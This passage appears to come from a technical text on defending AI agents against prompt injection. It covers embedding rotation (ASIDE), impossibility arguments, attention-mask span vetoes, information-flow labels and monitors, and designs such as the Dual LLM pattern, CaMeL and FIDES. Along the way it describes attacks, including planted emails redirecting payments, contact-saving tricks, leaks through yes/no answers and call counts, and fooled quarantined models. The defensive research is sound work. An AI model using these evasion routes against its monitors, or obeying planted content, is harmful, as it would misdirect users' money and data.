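A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In an ordinary model, the word "send" has the same embedding in the user's request and in a stranger's email, so the model has to use nearby markers to tell the two uses apart. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives them different embeddings.

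If e is a token's usual embedding, ASIDE uses e when the token belongs to an instruction and Re when it belongs to data. The fixed matrix R rotates the embedding by 90 degrees by splitting its numbers into pairs and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). Since a·(−b) + b·a = 0, each token's data embedding is at right angles to its instruction embedding. The surrounding program decides which tokens are data, so no text in an email, including a false delimiter, can remove the rotation.

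Zverev and colleagues trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instruction data with no attacks in it. They compared ASIDE with reserved delimiters and with an earlier method called ISE, which adds a learned vector to data embeddings instead of rotating them. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the six models:

| Indirect injection test | Delimiters | Learned vector (ISE) | Rotation (ASIDE) |
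|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 15% | 12% | 5% |
| BIPIA, code | 15% | 15% | 9% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 46% | 46% | 28% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 51% | 36% |

The averages combine very different results for individual models. On the in-distribution StruQ test, ASIDE cut the rate from 47 to 8 per cent for Qwen 3 8B, but only from 44.3 to 43.7 per cent for Llama 2 7B.

ISE failed even though its mark is as hard for an email to forge as ASIDE's. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could separate instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the first layer with either method. In later layers, the probe's accuracy on the ISE model fell to about the level of the model with delimiters, while its accuracy on the ASIDE model stayed higher. Even in the model with delimiters, the probe could reliably separate the two kinds of token after several layers, which is some evidence that models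 retain information about sources.

Zverev and colleagues also marked planted instructions as real ones by changing their embeddings without changing the text, and the model followed them almost twice as often. The mark therefore influences behaviour, but the model sometimes follows a planted instruction even when every word is correctly marked.

All these tests used a single exchange in which it was clear which text was instruction and which was data. The distinction is less clear in an agent's conversation. When the model summarizes an email and reads the summary back at the next step, someone has to decide whether the summary is data.

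### The argument from a single token stream

Results like these leave open whether a better method could succeed completely. Bhattarai and Vu offer a theorem, with a sketch of a proof, that training alone cannot. It has two premises:

1. The agent gives the model trusted instructions and untrusted content in a single stream of tokens.
2. The system decides whether a piece of text is a command from the tokens and the model's internal computation alone. No trusted component outside the model supplies a verified record of where the text came from.

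They conclude that every learned separation is forgeable, meaning that some text an attacker could write will make the model treat untrusted content as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability". In their sketch, they argue that a learned separation is a judgement about content, so an attacker who controls some of the content can look for text that will be misclassified.

If an attacker can produce exactly the token sequence that a trusted author would have produced, any function of that sequence gives the same result for both, however well it was trained. But the theorem is stronger than this, and it is false for a classifier that labels everything as data. Such a classifier satisfies both premises and no text can fool it, although an agent built on it would never follow any instructions. A correct version needs the further premise that the system obeys trusted instructions and that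 an attacker can reproduce whatever the system uses to recognise them.

Reserved delimiters can make that further premise false. If a front end keeps them out of untrusted text, a few lines of code can read the boundaries from the token stream without error, and the proof sketch doesn't rule out a network learning to do the same. Bhattarai and Vu could reply that such delimiters are a verified record of origin, so the second premise does not hold. That seems fair, but then the theorem does not cover an agent with a properly written chat template. Such an agent fails because the model doesn't always follow the markers it receives.

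"Non-zero probability" is also a weak condition. A model usually chooses each token at random from a distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary some positive probability, unless the developer cuts off the unlikely ones. A payment to the stranger then has non-zero probability after any text, including a harmless email from a friend. The practical risk depends on how large that probability is. If a million agents each read one malicious page a day, a probability of 10⁻¹² per page would lead to one successful attack about every 2,700 years, while a probability of one in a thousand would lead to about 1,000 every day. The theorem does not distinguish between these cases, so the reason to worry has to come from measured attack rates.

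Bhattarai and Vu add that the theorem implies only that training can't give a deterministic guarantee, not that every deployment will be compromised. Narisetty and colleagues likewise argue that defences inside the model offer no guarantee, and reject the stronger claim that they always fail. The weaker claim is well supported even without the theorem, since nobody has a method for proving that a large trained network will treat every possible email as data.

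### The argument from shared embeddings

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give a longer argument about architecture. It applies to models with three properties:

1. Trusted and untrusted text pass through the same embeddings and attention layers.
2. No mechanism beyond the attacker's reach keeps the two apart.
3. Decisions such as whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory come out of that shared computation.

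Their security property, Semantic-Faithful Control, requires these decisions to depend on the meaning of untrusted text, not on its encoding. If two untrusted texts u and u′ mean the same thing, the model should make the same decisions whether the trusted text s is followed by u or by u′.

The proof begins with the problem of recovering a text's source from the model's internal representation of it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

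P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the distributions never overlap. With TV = 0.98, for example, the best classifier would be wrong 1 per cent of the time. The next step is that untrusted text does reach the decisions, because the model attends to it. The last is that a meaning can have endlessly many encodings and training covers only finitely many, so good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared computation can guarantee the property.

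The error formula is standard, but Pant and colleagues apply it by assuming that the distributions overlap in the later layers, which the model's decisions depend on. This is a large part of what a sceptic would want them to prove. The distributions overlap at the embedding layer because the same word has the same embedding in both kinds of text, but by the later layers attention may have mixed in information from the role markers. Pant and colleagues tested the assumption on Llama 3.1 8B by measuring a distance between the hidden states of instruction texts and user messages. That distance gives only a lower limit on TV, so it can show that the distributions differ but not that they overlap.

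The last step has a more serious gap. The proof concludes that the property "fails" on an unseen encoding because training does not guarantee the right decision there. That doesn't follow, just as a sorting program tested on a thousand lists may sort every list correctly even though the tests don't guarantee it. The argument supports the claim that finite training cannot certify the property, but it does not show that every such model violates it.

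Even a sound proof would not quite be about prompt injection, because Semantic-Faithful Control requires a model to behave consistently across languages and encodings, whether or not it resists planted commands. A model that obeyed every planted command, in any language or encoding, would satisfy it perfectly. A small difference between languages would violate it, even if the model refused a planted command 99.9 per cent of the time in English and 99.8 per cent in French. Pant and colleagues nevertheless state as a corollary that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in these architectures.

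In the paper's own behavioural test, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused all five kinds of attack. The wording and length of their answers changed, which confirms that untrusted text affects the output but, as the paper acknowledges, does not break its property in the strict sense. Better evidence comes from a 2023 study it cites, in which Zou and colleagues found meaningless strings that turned refusals into compliance on several models, showing real violations in those models.

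The theorem does not cover three kinds of design: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, masks that forbid attention from one to the other, and external policy engines that make the decision outside the model. A reference monitor on tool calls is an external policy engine, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt it. Pant and colleagues say the theorem does not cover ASIDE either, because its mark cannot be forged. But ASIDE applies the mark only at the input, and every later layer can still mix the two kinds of text. Attacks on ASIDE succeed at rates of 5 to 36 per cent, so a design that the theorem does not cover can still be insecure.

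### Removing a span from the computation

An attention mask can give a guarantee. *What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) describes an exact span veto, in which the serving software marks a stretch of text and stops every position outside it from attending to any position inside it, at every layer and in every attention head. Tokens inside the span can still attend to each other and to earlier text.

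In a pure transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. At position i it computes a weighted sum

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ),

where vⱼ is the information available from position j and sᵢⱼ is a score for how relevant it is. For a position outside the span, the veto removes the span's positions from both sums. The one in the denominator matters too: if the software only set the span's weights to zero afterwards, the span's scores would already have changed all the other weights.

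The guarantee can be proved layer by layer. Suppose someone replaces the text in the span with different text of the same length in tokens. Nothing outside the span changes at the embedding layer, because each embedding depends only on its own token. Each later layer computes the values at outside positions only from the previous layer's values at outside positions, so these don't change either. The model writes its answer and tool calls at positions outside the span, so their probabilities also stay the same.

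This is noninterference, which means that changing the untrusted input changes nothing in the protected output. The proof doesn't depend on what the text says or on how the model was trained, so no attack text can get around it. Russinovich checks the result on the serving software by swapping the text in the span and confirming that every activation outside the span is identical to the last bit. This requires the software to be deterministic and to give the same result whichever other requests it processes at the same time. Some newer models carry information forward in a running state as well as through attention, and for those the software has to recompute the state as if the span were absent.

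The proof holds the span's length and position fixed because both can affect the rest of the computation. A longer email moves the text after it to later positions, and the model could respond to that. If an attacker can choose any length from 1 to 4,096 tokens, the length can carry up to 12 bits, far less than the 33 or so needed for a ten-digit account number. If a leak of that size matters, the software can pad every span to a standard length.

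The veto also makes the span useless to the model. Russinovich put eight facts only inside marked spans and asked the model about them. It recovered all eight without the veto and none with it. In the plumber example, a veto on the stranger's email would keep his account number out of the payment, but the developer would first have to know which email was his. If she vetoed all incoming mail, the agent couldn't read the invoice. Noninterference makes this loss unavoidable, because an invoice for 240 euros and one for 250 can have the same length in tokens, and the model would then have to request the same payment for both.

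## Labels on data and what they can guarantee

Information-flow control, unlike a span veto, lets the model read everything. Software outside the model labels each piece of data, works out a label for whatever the agent derives from it, and checks the labels before an action runs. The software can therefore block a payment to the stranger even if his email has convinced the model to make it.

### Denning's flow model

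Ordinary access control restricts who may open a file, but not where its contents go afterwards, so someone with permission to read a secret document can copy it into a public one. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning proposed controlling the flow itself. Her model gives every file, variable and user a security class, or label. A ⊑ B means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that this relation forbids.

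Most of the structure follows from consistency. Data can always stay where it is, so A ⊑ A. If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, then A ⊑ C, since otherwise a program could evade the rule by copying a value through an intermediate file. If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ A, one of the labels is redundant. Some pairs, such as medical and financial records, may allow no flow in either direction.

When a program combines values a and b, labelled A and B, the result needs a label too. The join, A ⊔ B, is the lowest label that both A and B can flow to. The result's label can't be lower than A or B, because a + b reveals a whenever b is zero, and it needn't be higher than the join, because a file that may receive a and b separately could hold the combination anyway. A lattice is a set of labels in which every pair has a join and a highest label that can flow to both. Costa and colleagues need only the joins for agents.

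### Secrecy, trust and sets of people

The simplest secrecy labels are L (public) and H (secret), with L ⊑ H. The simplest integrity labels are T (trusted) and U (untrusted), with T ⊑ U. Higher labels carry more restrictions, so untrusted data ranks above trusted data, and T ⊔ U = U.

Labels can also be sets of people. Suppose users A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. A summary of both may go only to B and C:

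{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A is not allowed to read the second document, and D is not allowed to read the first. If the same sets list who could have written each document, the join is their union, {A, B, C, D}, because any of the four could have influenced the summary. A label therefore rises as its set of readers shrinks or its set of writers grows.

An agent needs both kinds of protection, so each piece of data gets a pair of labels, and the program joins each half separately. For example, a text that draws on the user's private diary, labeled (T, H), and a public web page, labeled (U, L), is both untrusted and secret, because (T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H).

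### Biba's integrity rules

Denning's examples mostly concern secrecy. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model addresses integrity in a similar way, and Narisetty and colleagues apply two of its rules to agents. When the language model reads untrusted data, the agent's integrity level falls to that of the data. An agent at the lower level may not authorise a high-integrity action. Both rules are necessary, because the first records the contamination and the second blocks the action.

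Biba also considered a stricter policy, under which a program may not read data below its own level. The agent would then stay trusted, but it couldn't open the plumber's email. Letting the level fall allows the agent to read the email, but the level can't rise again until the program restarts. One careless read can therefore stop a program from doing its job until then.

### Endorsement and declassification

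Joins can only raise a label, so a system without exceptions tends to end up with most of its data untrusted and secret. Endorsement is a deliberate decision to let data from an untrusted source influence a protected action. Declassification, its counterpart for confidentiality, is a deliberate decision to release data to people its label excludes. The user endorses the amount when she looks at the invoice and confirms the 240 euros. She declassifies part of her calendar when she lets the agent send the plumber her free afternoons.

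Each exception deliberately weakens the rule, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the decision to allow the exception. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might relabel a document as trusted after a classifier detects no prompt injection in it, but they warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested declassification in FlowSeal, a defence for assistants that hold private records. The records carry ownership labels, and a check outside the agent's model covers every call that writes or shares data. When the check needs a judgement about meaning, a separate model call compares the protected records with the proposed output. That call doesn't see the conversation, so an outsider can't prompt it directly but may still influence the wording of the output.

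In one attack used to test FlowSeal, an outsider invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, which makes disclosure look like ordinary teamwork. FlowSeal cut the leak rate for this attack from 52.2 to 0.5 per cent. Across all the tests, it leaked between 0 and 3.3 per cent of items and completed 72.4 per cent of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best of the other defences. These results are good, but they are measured rates rather than guarantees, and the tests left out prompt injection.

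### An agent loop with labels

Costa and colleagues add labels to the ordinary agent loop. Their basic version works as follows:

1. The system message and the user's request normally start as trusted and public.
2. The program keeps one label for the whole conversation, the join of the labels of every message in it.
3. The model's reply takes the join of the conversation's label and the label of the tool descriptions. If the reply requests a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument get this label.
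4. The program checks the requested call against a rule, and runs it only if it passes.
5. The program labels the tool's result and adds it to the conversation, which may raise the conversation's label.

For a tool f with n arguments, the result's label is

ℓ_result = ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊔ (the join of τ(x) for every x in R(f)).

Here ℓ_f is the label on the choice of tool, ℓᵢ is the label of the i-th argument, R(f) is the set of stored items the tool may read, and τ(x) is the label of item x. Anything the tool may have changed also gets ℓ_result.

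In step 3, the program doesn't look at what the model wrote, so an attacker can't make the label less restrictive by writing a persuasive email. But the program treats every message as if it had influenced the reply, because nobody can trace influence through a language model exactly.

Labelling stored data helps with the `add_contact` trick, in which a stranger's email gets the agent to save him as a contact and pay him later. If the program allows the save, the new entry becomes untrusted, and a later lookup returns his account number as untrusted. A single label for the whole address book would make the user's own entries untrusted too. Costa and colleagues allow a separate label on each field of a tool's result, which avoids this problem if each stored field also has its own label.

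### The rules for actions and for secrets

The rule for consequential actions permits a call only if

ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = (T, anything).

The agent must have chosen the tool and every argument with no untrusted text in its context. The confidentiality rule covers arguments that a call sends to other people. If S is the set of people who may read the data and R is the set of people who will receive it, the program permits the call only if S ⊑ R, meaning everyone in R belongs to S.

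The confidentiality rule alone doesn't stop prompt injection. The stranger could still choose the agent's actions, but he couldn't use them to send mail to people who aren't allowed to read it. On its own, the rule for consequential actions lets an agent send private data to an outsider if nothing untrusted is in the context. Costa and colleagues call this a form of robust declassification and assume that such a release is intentional. That seems reasonable with respect to attackers, though a model can also misread its user.

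In the AgentDojo tests, the combination of conditions varied by tool. A payment requires a trusted context. An email may be sent if every recipient may read its contents and it contains no untrusted link, or if the context is trusted. Adding people to a calendar event must satisfy both conditions.

### The plumber's invoice

Here is the plumber example with integrity labels only:

| New text in the conversation | Its label | Conversation's label afterwards |
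|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and the request to pay the invoice | Trusted | Trusted |
| Model's request to search the email | Trusted | Trusted |
| The invoice and the stranger's email | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Model's request for the plumber's address-book entry | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| The address-book entry | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Model's request to call `send_payment` | Untrusted | Program blocks the call |

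The address-book entry is labelled untrusted even though the user typed it, because the model asked for it after reading the emails and the stranger might have influenced which entry it looked up. Looking up the plumber before reading the emails wouldn't help. The entry would be trusted, but the model would still write the account number into the payment request after reading the emails, and everything it writes after that point is untrusted.

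The program blocks the payment even if the stranger never writes, because the genuine invoice is also an email from outside. Any other untrusted email has the same effect. If the user asks for a summary of a newsletter and then, in the same conversation, tells the agent to pay the plumber 240 euros, the program blocks that payment too, although the newsletter is unrelated.

The confidentiality rule would add another obstacle. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, so the user and the plumber may read the invoice. If only the user may read the address book, the join of the two labels leaves the user as the only permitted reader, and the agent may not send the account number even to the bank. The developer would have to declassify the number for the bank.

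### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

A reference monitor observes a single run of the agent as it happens. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies exactly which policies such a monitor can enforce. In Basin's (2012) summary, the monitor must be able to judge compliance from the sequence of actions, and a compliant run must contain no violation at any earlier point. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. An example is "No payment after reading untrusted mail", because the monitor can recognise the forbidden payment and stop it. The monitor cannot enforce "The agent eventually pays every invoice", because at any point the agent might still pay later.

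A safety property tests each run separately. Noninterference compares runs. For payments, it requires that for every pair of possible runs s₁ and s₂,

if trusted(s₁) = trusted(s₂), then payments(s₁) = payments(s₂).

Suppose the agent reads the stranger's email and pays 240 euros. To tell whether the email affected the payment, the monitor would have to know what the agent would have done with a different email, but that run never took place. A single run can look acceptable even if the email did affect the payment.

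Denning gives a small program, originally by Fenton, that defeats a monitor which updates labels as the program runs. The variable a holds a secret, and the other two start out public:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

If a is true, the program skips the second line, so c stays false and public. The third line then sets b to true, and b stays public because it depended only on c. If a is false, the second line sets c to true and marks it secret. The program then skips the third line, so b stays false and public. Either way, b ends up equal to a but labelled public, because the monitor doesn't account for the information revealed by skipping an assignment.

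This is an implicit flow, in which a program's choice of action conveys information. In an explicit flow, the program copies or transforms the data itself. Denning's remedy was to analyse the program before it runs and find the branches it might skip. An agent has no finished program to analyse, because the model chooses each step as it goes.

A monitor can still enforce a stricter safety property that implies noninterference. Denning describes two systems in which a process could read only data at or below its level and write only to places at or above that level. This rule secures every explicit or implicit flow between stored objects without analysis of what the process computes.

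The basic agent loop achieves something similar for integrity within one conversation. If two runs have the same trusted data but different emails, a deterministic model receives the same text and requests the same calls in both until the agent reads its first email. After that, the rule blocks every consequential call, so the agent performs the same consequential actions in both runs.

The argument assumes correct labels and treats every tool that changes anything as consequential. If an agent may still write notes after reading untrusted mail, the mail can lead it not to write one, and the missing note can influence a later conversation that contains nothing untrusted. Denning describes the same failure in two processes that share a variable, where the second process starts with a clean label.

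### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for confidentiality because in practice it would forbid writing to public places after any call that may have read a secret. They aim instead for explicit secrecy, a property that Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues proposed in *Explicit Secrecy* (2016) to describe what taint tracking guarantees. *We are Family* (2017), by Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, describes a range of methods from tainting, which tracks only data flow, to full information-flow control, which also tracks control flow. Methods that track only data flow miss some leaks but block fewer harmless programs.

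For an agent, let d₁ and d₂ be two states of its surroundings, and write d₁ =_L d₂ if they agree on everything public. Let g be the combined effect on those surroundings of the steps the agent took in a run from d₁. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every such run and every d₂ with d₁ =_L d₂,

g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

Repeating the steps the agent actually took, but with different secrets in its surroundings, should leave everything public unchanged.

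Because g is fixed, the definition ignores what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of steps. It also ignores timing and the size of network messages. Costa and colleagues call the leak through the sequence of tool calls limited, but it can grow with the number of calls. Ten calls, each to one of eight tools, can carry up to 30 bits, nearly enough for a ten-digit account number. Refusals can also leak information. Denning points out that a program could convey a secret number x by attempting x forbidden operations, if the program's owner can count the attempts in a log.

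As written, the agent version of the definition seems to leave out more than this. Suppose the agent reads a secret code, 1234, and posts it publicly. The code reaches the model in a message, and Costa and colleagues count messages as part of the agent's command, not as part of d. The step recorded in g is therefore "post 1234". Repeating that step when the secret is 5678 still posts 1234, so the public results match and the agent satisfies the definition even though it published the secret. A better version would let the text of tool results and arguments vary along with the secrets.

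The confidentiality rule does block this leak, because the argument containing the code is labelled secret. But the rule checks only arguments. A tool that takes a message number and forwards that message reads the private text itself, and the number may be public. The rule would then allow the call, even though the call would be a violation under the definition.

The rule and the definition therefore cover different leaks, and the 2025 paper contains no theorem connecting them. A developer can close the gap in the rule by also checking the labels of any data a tool reads before the tool sends anything out.

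### The deterministic model

The definition assumes that the model is deterministic, so each situation has exactly one next step and g is a well-defined function. Deployed models usually sample tokens, so the same conversation can lead to different calls.

Explicit secrecy can still apply when a model's output is sampled randomly. A sampler uses random numbers to choose tokens, and once those numbers are fixed, the model's output depends only on its input. If explicit secrecy holds for every possible sequence of random numbers, it holds for whichever sequence is drawn. This argument requires that the random numbers not depend on the secrets and that the serving software not let one customer's data affect another's output.

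The definition of noninterference needs a larger change. It has to compare the probability of each payment across runs with different emails, because two such runs could end in different payments by chance.

Before a tool call runs, the program computes the labels from the sources in the context and applies the rule to the call that the model requested. A different random choice may produce a different request, but the program gives that request the same label and applies the same rule, so the check doesn't rely on determinism.

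### Over-tainting

A way of propagating labels is sound if nothing influenced by untrusted data is ever labelled as trusted. Taking the join of all the labels in the context is sound because it assumes that everything in the context influenced everything after it. But it leads to over-tainting, in which the system labels so much data as untrusted that it blocks legitimate actions, such as the payment that fails because of a newsletter.

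Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo by running the basic loop with and without checks. These are the percentages of user tasks completed when nobody was attacking, averaged over five runs, for two OpenAI models from 2024:

| Setting | GPT-4o, no checks | GPT-4o, checks | o1, no checks | o1, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 70.0 | 48.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 |
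| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 96.2 | 37.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 87.6 | 17.1 |

Task completion fell little in travel because many of the tasks use tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as no secret leaks. In banking, where payments need a trusted context, both models finished 37.5 per cent of tasks. Newer models would probably not do much better with the same loop and rules, since the rules block forbidden payments however capable the model is.

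With GPT-4o, the checks reduced the number of successful injections from 152 to zero, after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. They had labelled every field that an AgentDojo attack targets as untrusted, so the labels were right for these attacks by design.

Over-tainting accounts for only part of the lost utility. Costa and colleagues report that many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, so the payment depends on untrusted text. More precise labels, based on estimates of which inputs influenced an output, could allow the payment that follows the newsletter. Keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context, as FIDES does, could also allow it.

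Neither would make the invoice's figure of 240 euros trusted. A rule that requires every argument to be trusted would block the payment until someone endorsed that figure, even if its label were perfectly accurate.

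## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions

In the basic agent loop, reading an unrelated newsletter blocks a later payment because the same model reads the newsletter and requests the payment. If the planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next tool call, never reads the newsletter, the planner's context stays trusted and the payment can go ahead. Several designs therefore store untrusted text outside the planner's context and give the planner only a name for it. If a task requires reading the text, a second model reads it.

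### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an agent with two models and a controller. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. The controller is ordinary software that runs the tools and carries values between the models. If the user asks for a summary of her latest email, the run goes like this:

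1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the summary when it shows the reply to the user.

A command planted in an email can spoil the quarantined model's summary, but that model can't call a tool. Willison allows one exception to the rule that the quarantined model's output never reaches the privileged model. If the output should be one of a fixed list of categories, the controller may pass it on after checking that it is on the list.

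Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated to build. Each new feature could let untrusted text reach the privileged model, for example through an error message that quotes an email, and one such mistake undoes the protection.

The pattern also has a flaw that researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out two years later. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, repeats their example. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model uses the quarantined model to find the address, but text planted in the notes makes the quarantined model return an attacker's address, and the controller sends the document there. The privileged model chose the right actions, but one argument was wrong. The plumber's payment could fail in the same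 way if the planner used the quarantined model to find the account number in the emails.

### CaMeL's fixed program

The DeepMind researchers' own system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program for the whole task before the agent opens any untrusted data. For the plumber, the program might look like this:

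```
emails = search_email("plumbing invoice")
amount = ask_quarantined("What is the invoice total?", emails, type=float)
contact = find_contact("plumber")
send_payment(account=contact.account, amount=amount)
```

An email can't add a line to this program, because the program is complete before the search runs. The program is written in a restricted form of Python. The researchers' own interpreter runs it and attaches tags, which they call capabilities, to every value. The tags record the value's source and who may read it, and anything the program computes from the value inherits them. Here `amount` carries the tag of the emails, and `contact.account` carries the tag of the address book.

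Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a rule for that tool. A rule for `send_payment` could require an account from the address book. If the privileged model had taken the account from the emails, the tag would show that source, and the interpreter would refuse the payment or ask the user. In Bob's case, CaMeL can't find the right address either, but it can stop the agent from using the wrong one without asking the user.

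The program can contain loops, so data can still affect how often a step runs. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, note that an observer could learn a secret number by counting the calls in such a loop.

Splitting the work between two models can also improve privacy. Willison explains that the privileged model's provider never receives the user's emails, and that the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer.

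The drawback is that the privileged model can't revise its program after seeing what a tool returned. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with FIDES, whose planner can choose to read hidden data and revise its plan, but then loses permission for some later actions.

### Hidden variables in FIDES

FIDES is the planner that Costa and colleagues built on their labelled agent loop. It chooses one step at a time, like the basic planner, but the program hides any data that would raise the label of its context. When a tool returns a result, the program compares the label ℓ of each field with the context's label ℓ_ctx:

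- If ℓ ⊑ ℓ_ctx, the planner sees the field, since reading it would not change the context's label.
- Otherwise, the program stores the field and its label in a new variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

A trusted date on an untrusted email therefore stays visible. The original Dual LLM pattern has no such comparison of labels.

The planner can use a variable's name as an argument in a tool call. The program replaces the name with the stored value, then checks the labels before running the call. The choice of tool takes the label of the planner's context, while the stored value keeps its own label. In the basic loop, every argument had the same label as the choice of tool. With separate labels, a rule for sending messages can require a trusted recipient and still allow untrusted text in the message.

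In the plumber example, the planner's context now stays trusted throughout:

| Planner's request | What the planner sees afterwards | Label of the context |
|---|---|---|
| Search the email for plumbing invoices | Names of variables that hold the emails | Trusted |
| Find the plumber in the address book | The account number the user typed | Trusted |
| Ask the quarantined model for the invoice total | The name of a variable | Trusted |
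| Pay that total to that account | The bank's confirmation | Trusted |

The last row assumes a rule that requires the choice of tool and the account to be trusted, but allows an untrusted amount. A stricter rule would still block the payment, because the amount came from an email. Under the looser rule, the stranger can't redirect the money, but if the quarantined model reads his email and the email causes it to report 2,400 euros, the agent overpays the plumber.

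The structure of a result can also influence a planner when the text is hidden. In a sample run from Costa and colleagues, the user asks the agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The program hides the channel names and messages but leaves the number of messages in each list visible to the planner, which correctly picks an empty channel. Anyone who can post in a channel can change that number, and so could influence where the agent adds Alice, even though the planner's context is still labeled trusted. To prevent this, the program would have to label the length of each list as well as its contents.

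### Tasks that do and don't depend on the data

Hiding text works best when the planner can choose its actions without knowing what the text says. Costa and colleagues define this property by letting ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of action sequences that complete task t when the agent's surroundings are in state d. A task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every possible state:

⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d.

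For this purpose, a variable's name must count as the same argument whatever the variable contains. A task is data-dependent if no single sequence works in every state. Costa and colleagues illustrate the difference with three tasks that use the same mailbox.

A user asks the agent to forward her top three emails to someone in a Slack message. The planner calls `read_emails`, receives a variable name, and passes that name to `send_message`. No model has to read the emails, and the same two calls work whatever the emails contain.

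To summarise the emails, the planner has the quarantined model write a summary between those two calls and sends the variable that holds it. The task is still data-independent, because the sequence of calls is the same for any three emails. An instruction in an email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, but it can't make the agent send the message to someone else.

**Creating an event if an email requests a meeting.** This task is data-dependent, because the agent should call `set_event` only if there is a request. FIDES can handle it in five steps:

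1. The planner calls `read_emails` and receives a variable name.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request and requires a yes or no answer.
3. It reads that answer with a tool called `inspect`.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model to extract the details into another variable.
5. It passes that variable to `set_event`.

After step 3, the planner's context contains one word derived from untrusted email, so a strict rule would block the event. Costa and colleagues propose a looser rule for such cases, because a yes or no alone is unlikely to carry an attack. The date and the guests' names never enter the planner's context.

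The looser rule stops the email from giving the planner a new command, but the email's author still decides whether the agent creates an event. The user asked for this, and an unwanted meeting does little harm. If she had asked the agent to pay any invoice that arrived by email, the same yes or no answer would decide whether it paid. Narisetty and colleagues say the deepest open problem for defences outside the model is tasks in which untrusted content must drive an action. They find no principled account of which of these tasks an agent can perform securely.

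Some requests can't be reduced to a yes-or-no answer. If the user asks the agent to complete today's tasks in her to-do app, the planner has to learn what the tasks are. A fixed list of possible tasks helps only if it includes hers. Otherwise the planner must read the entries, and its context becomes untrusted if anyone else can add to them.

### How much a typed answer can carry

FIDES can include a value's type in its label. Costa and colleagues order the types by how much information they can hold:

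yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text.

A rule can then let an untrusted yes or no influence a protected action while blocking untrusted free text. This is endorsement with a limit on how much untrusted information gets through. The limit holds only if software forces the quarantined model's answer into the required type. Costa and colleagues propose doing this with constrained decoding, which prevents the model from generating anything else.

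An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits, and k such answers have nᵏ possible combinations:

| Answers the planner reads | Possible combinations | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no | 2 | 1 |
| One choice from eight actions | 8 | 3 |
| Twenty yes/no answers | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Thirty-four yes/no answers | About 17 billion | 34 |

Thirty-four yes or no answers are enough to encode any ten-digit account number, but the type labels don't record how many answers the planner has read. In any lattice, joining a label with itself gives the same label, so the context has the type "yes/no" after one answer or thirty-four. A rule that allows a payment because the label implies only one bit of influence would then be wrong. The developer needs to count the answers separately.

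A small number of bits can still decide something important. One travel task in AgentDojo asks the agent to book a hotel in Paris if its rating is above 4. In the run printed by Costa and colleagues, the quarantined model reads the reviews, and the planner sees only the word "true", a single bit, and makes the booking. A hotel owner could therefore get a booking by planting a review that fools the quarantined model into returning "true".

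Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, rely on the form of the answer more than its capacity. They let the planner read whole numbers, decimals, yes or no answers and choices from a fixed list, because none of these can express a new command. They built three agents on this principle:

- In a shopping agent, the quarantined model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The planner sees the median scores and the number of reviews.
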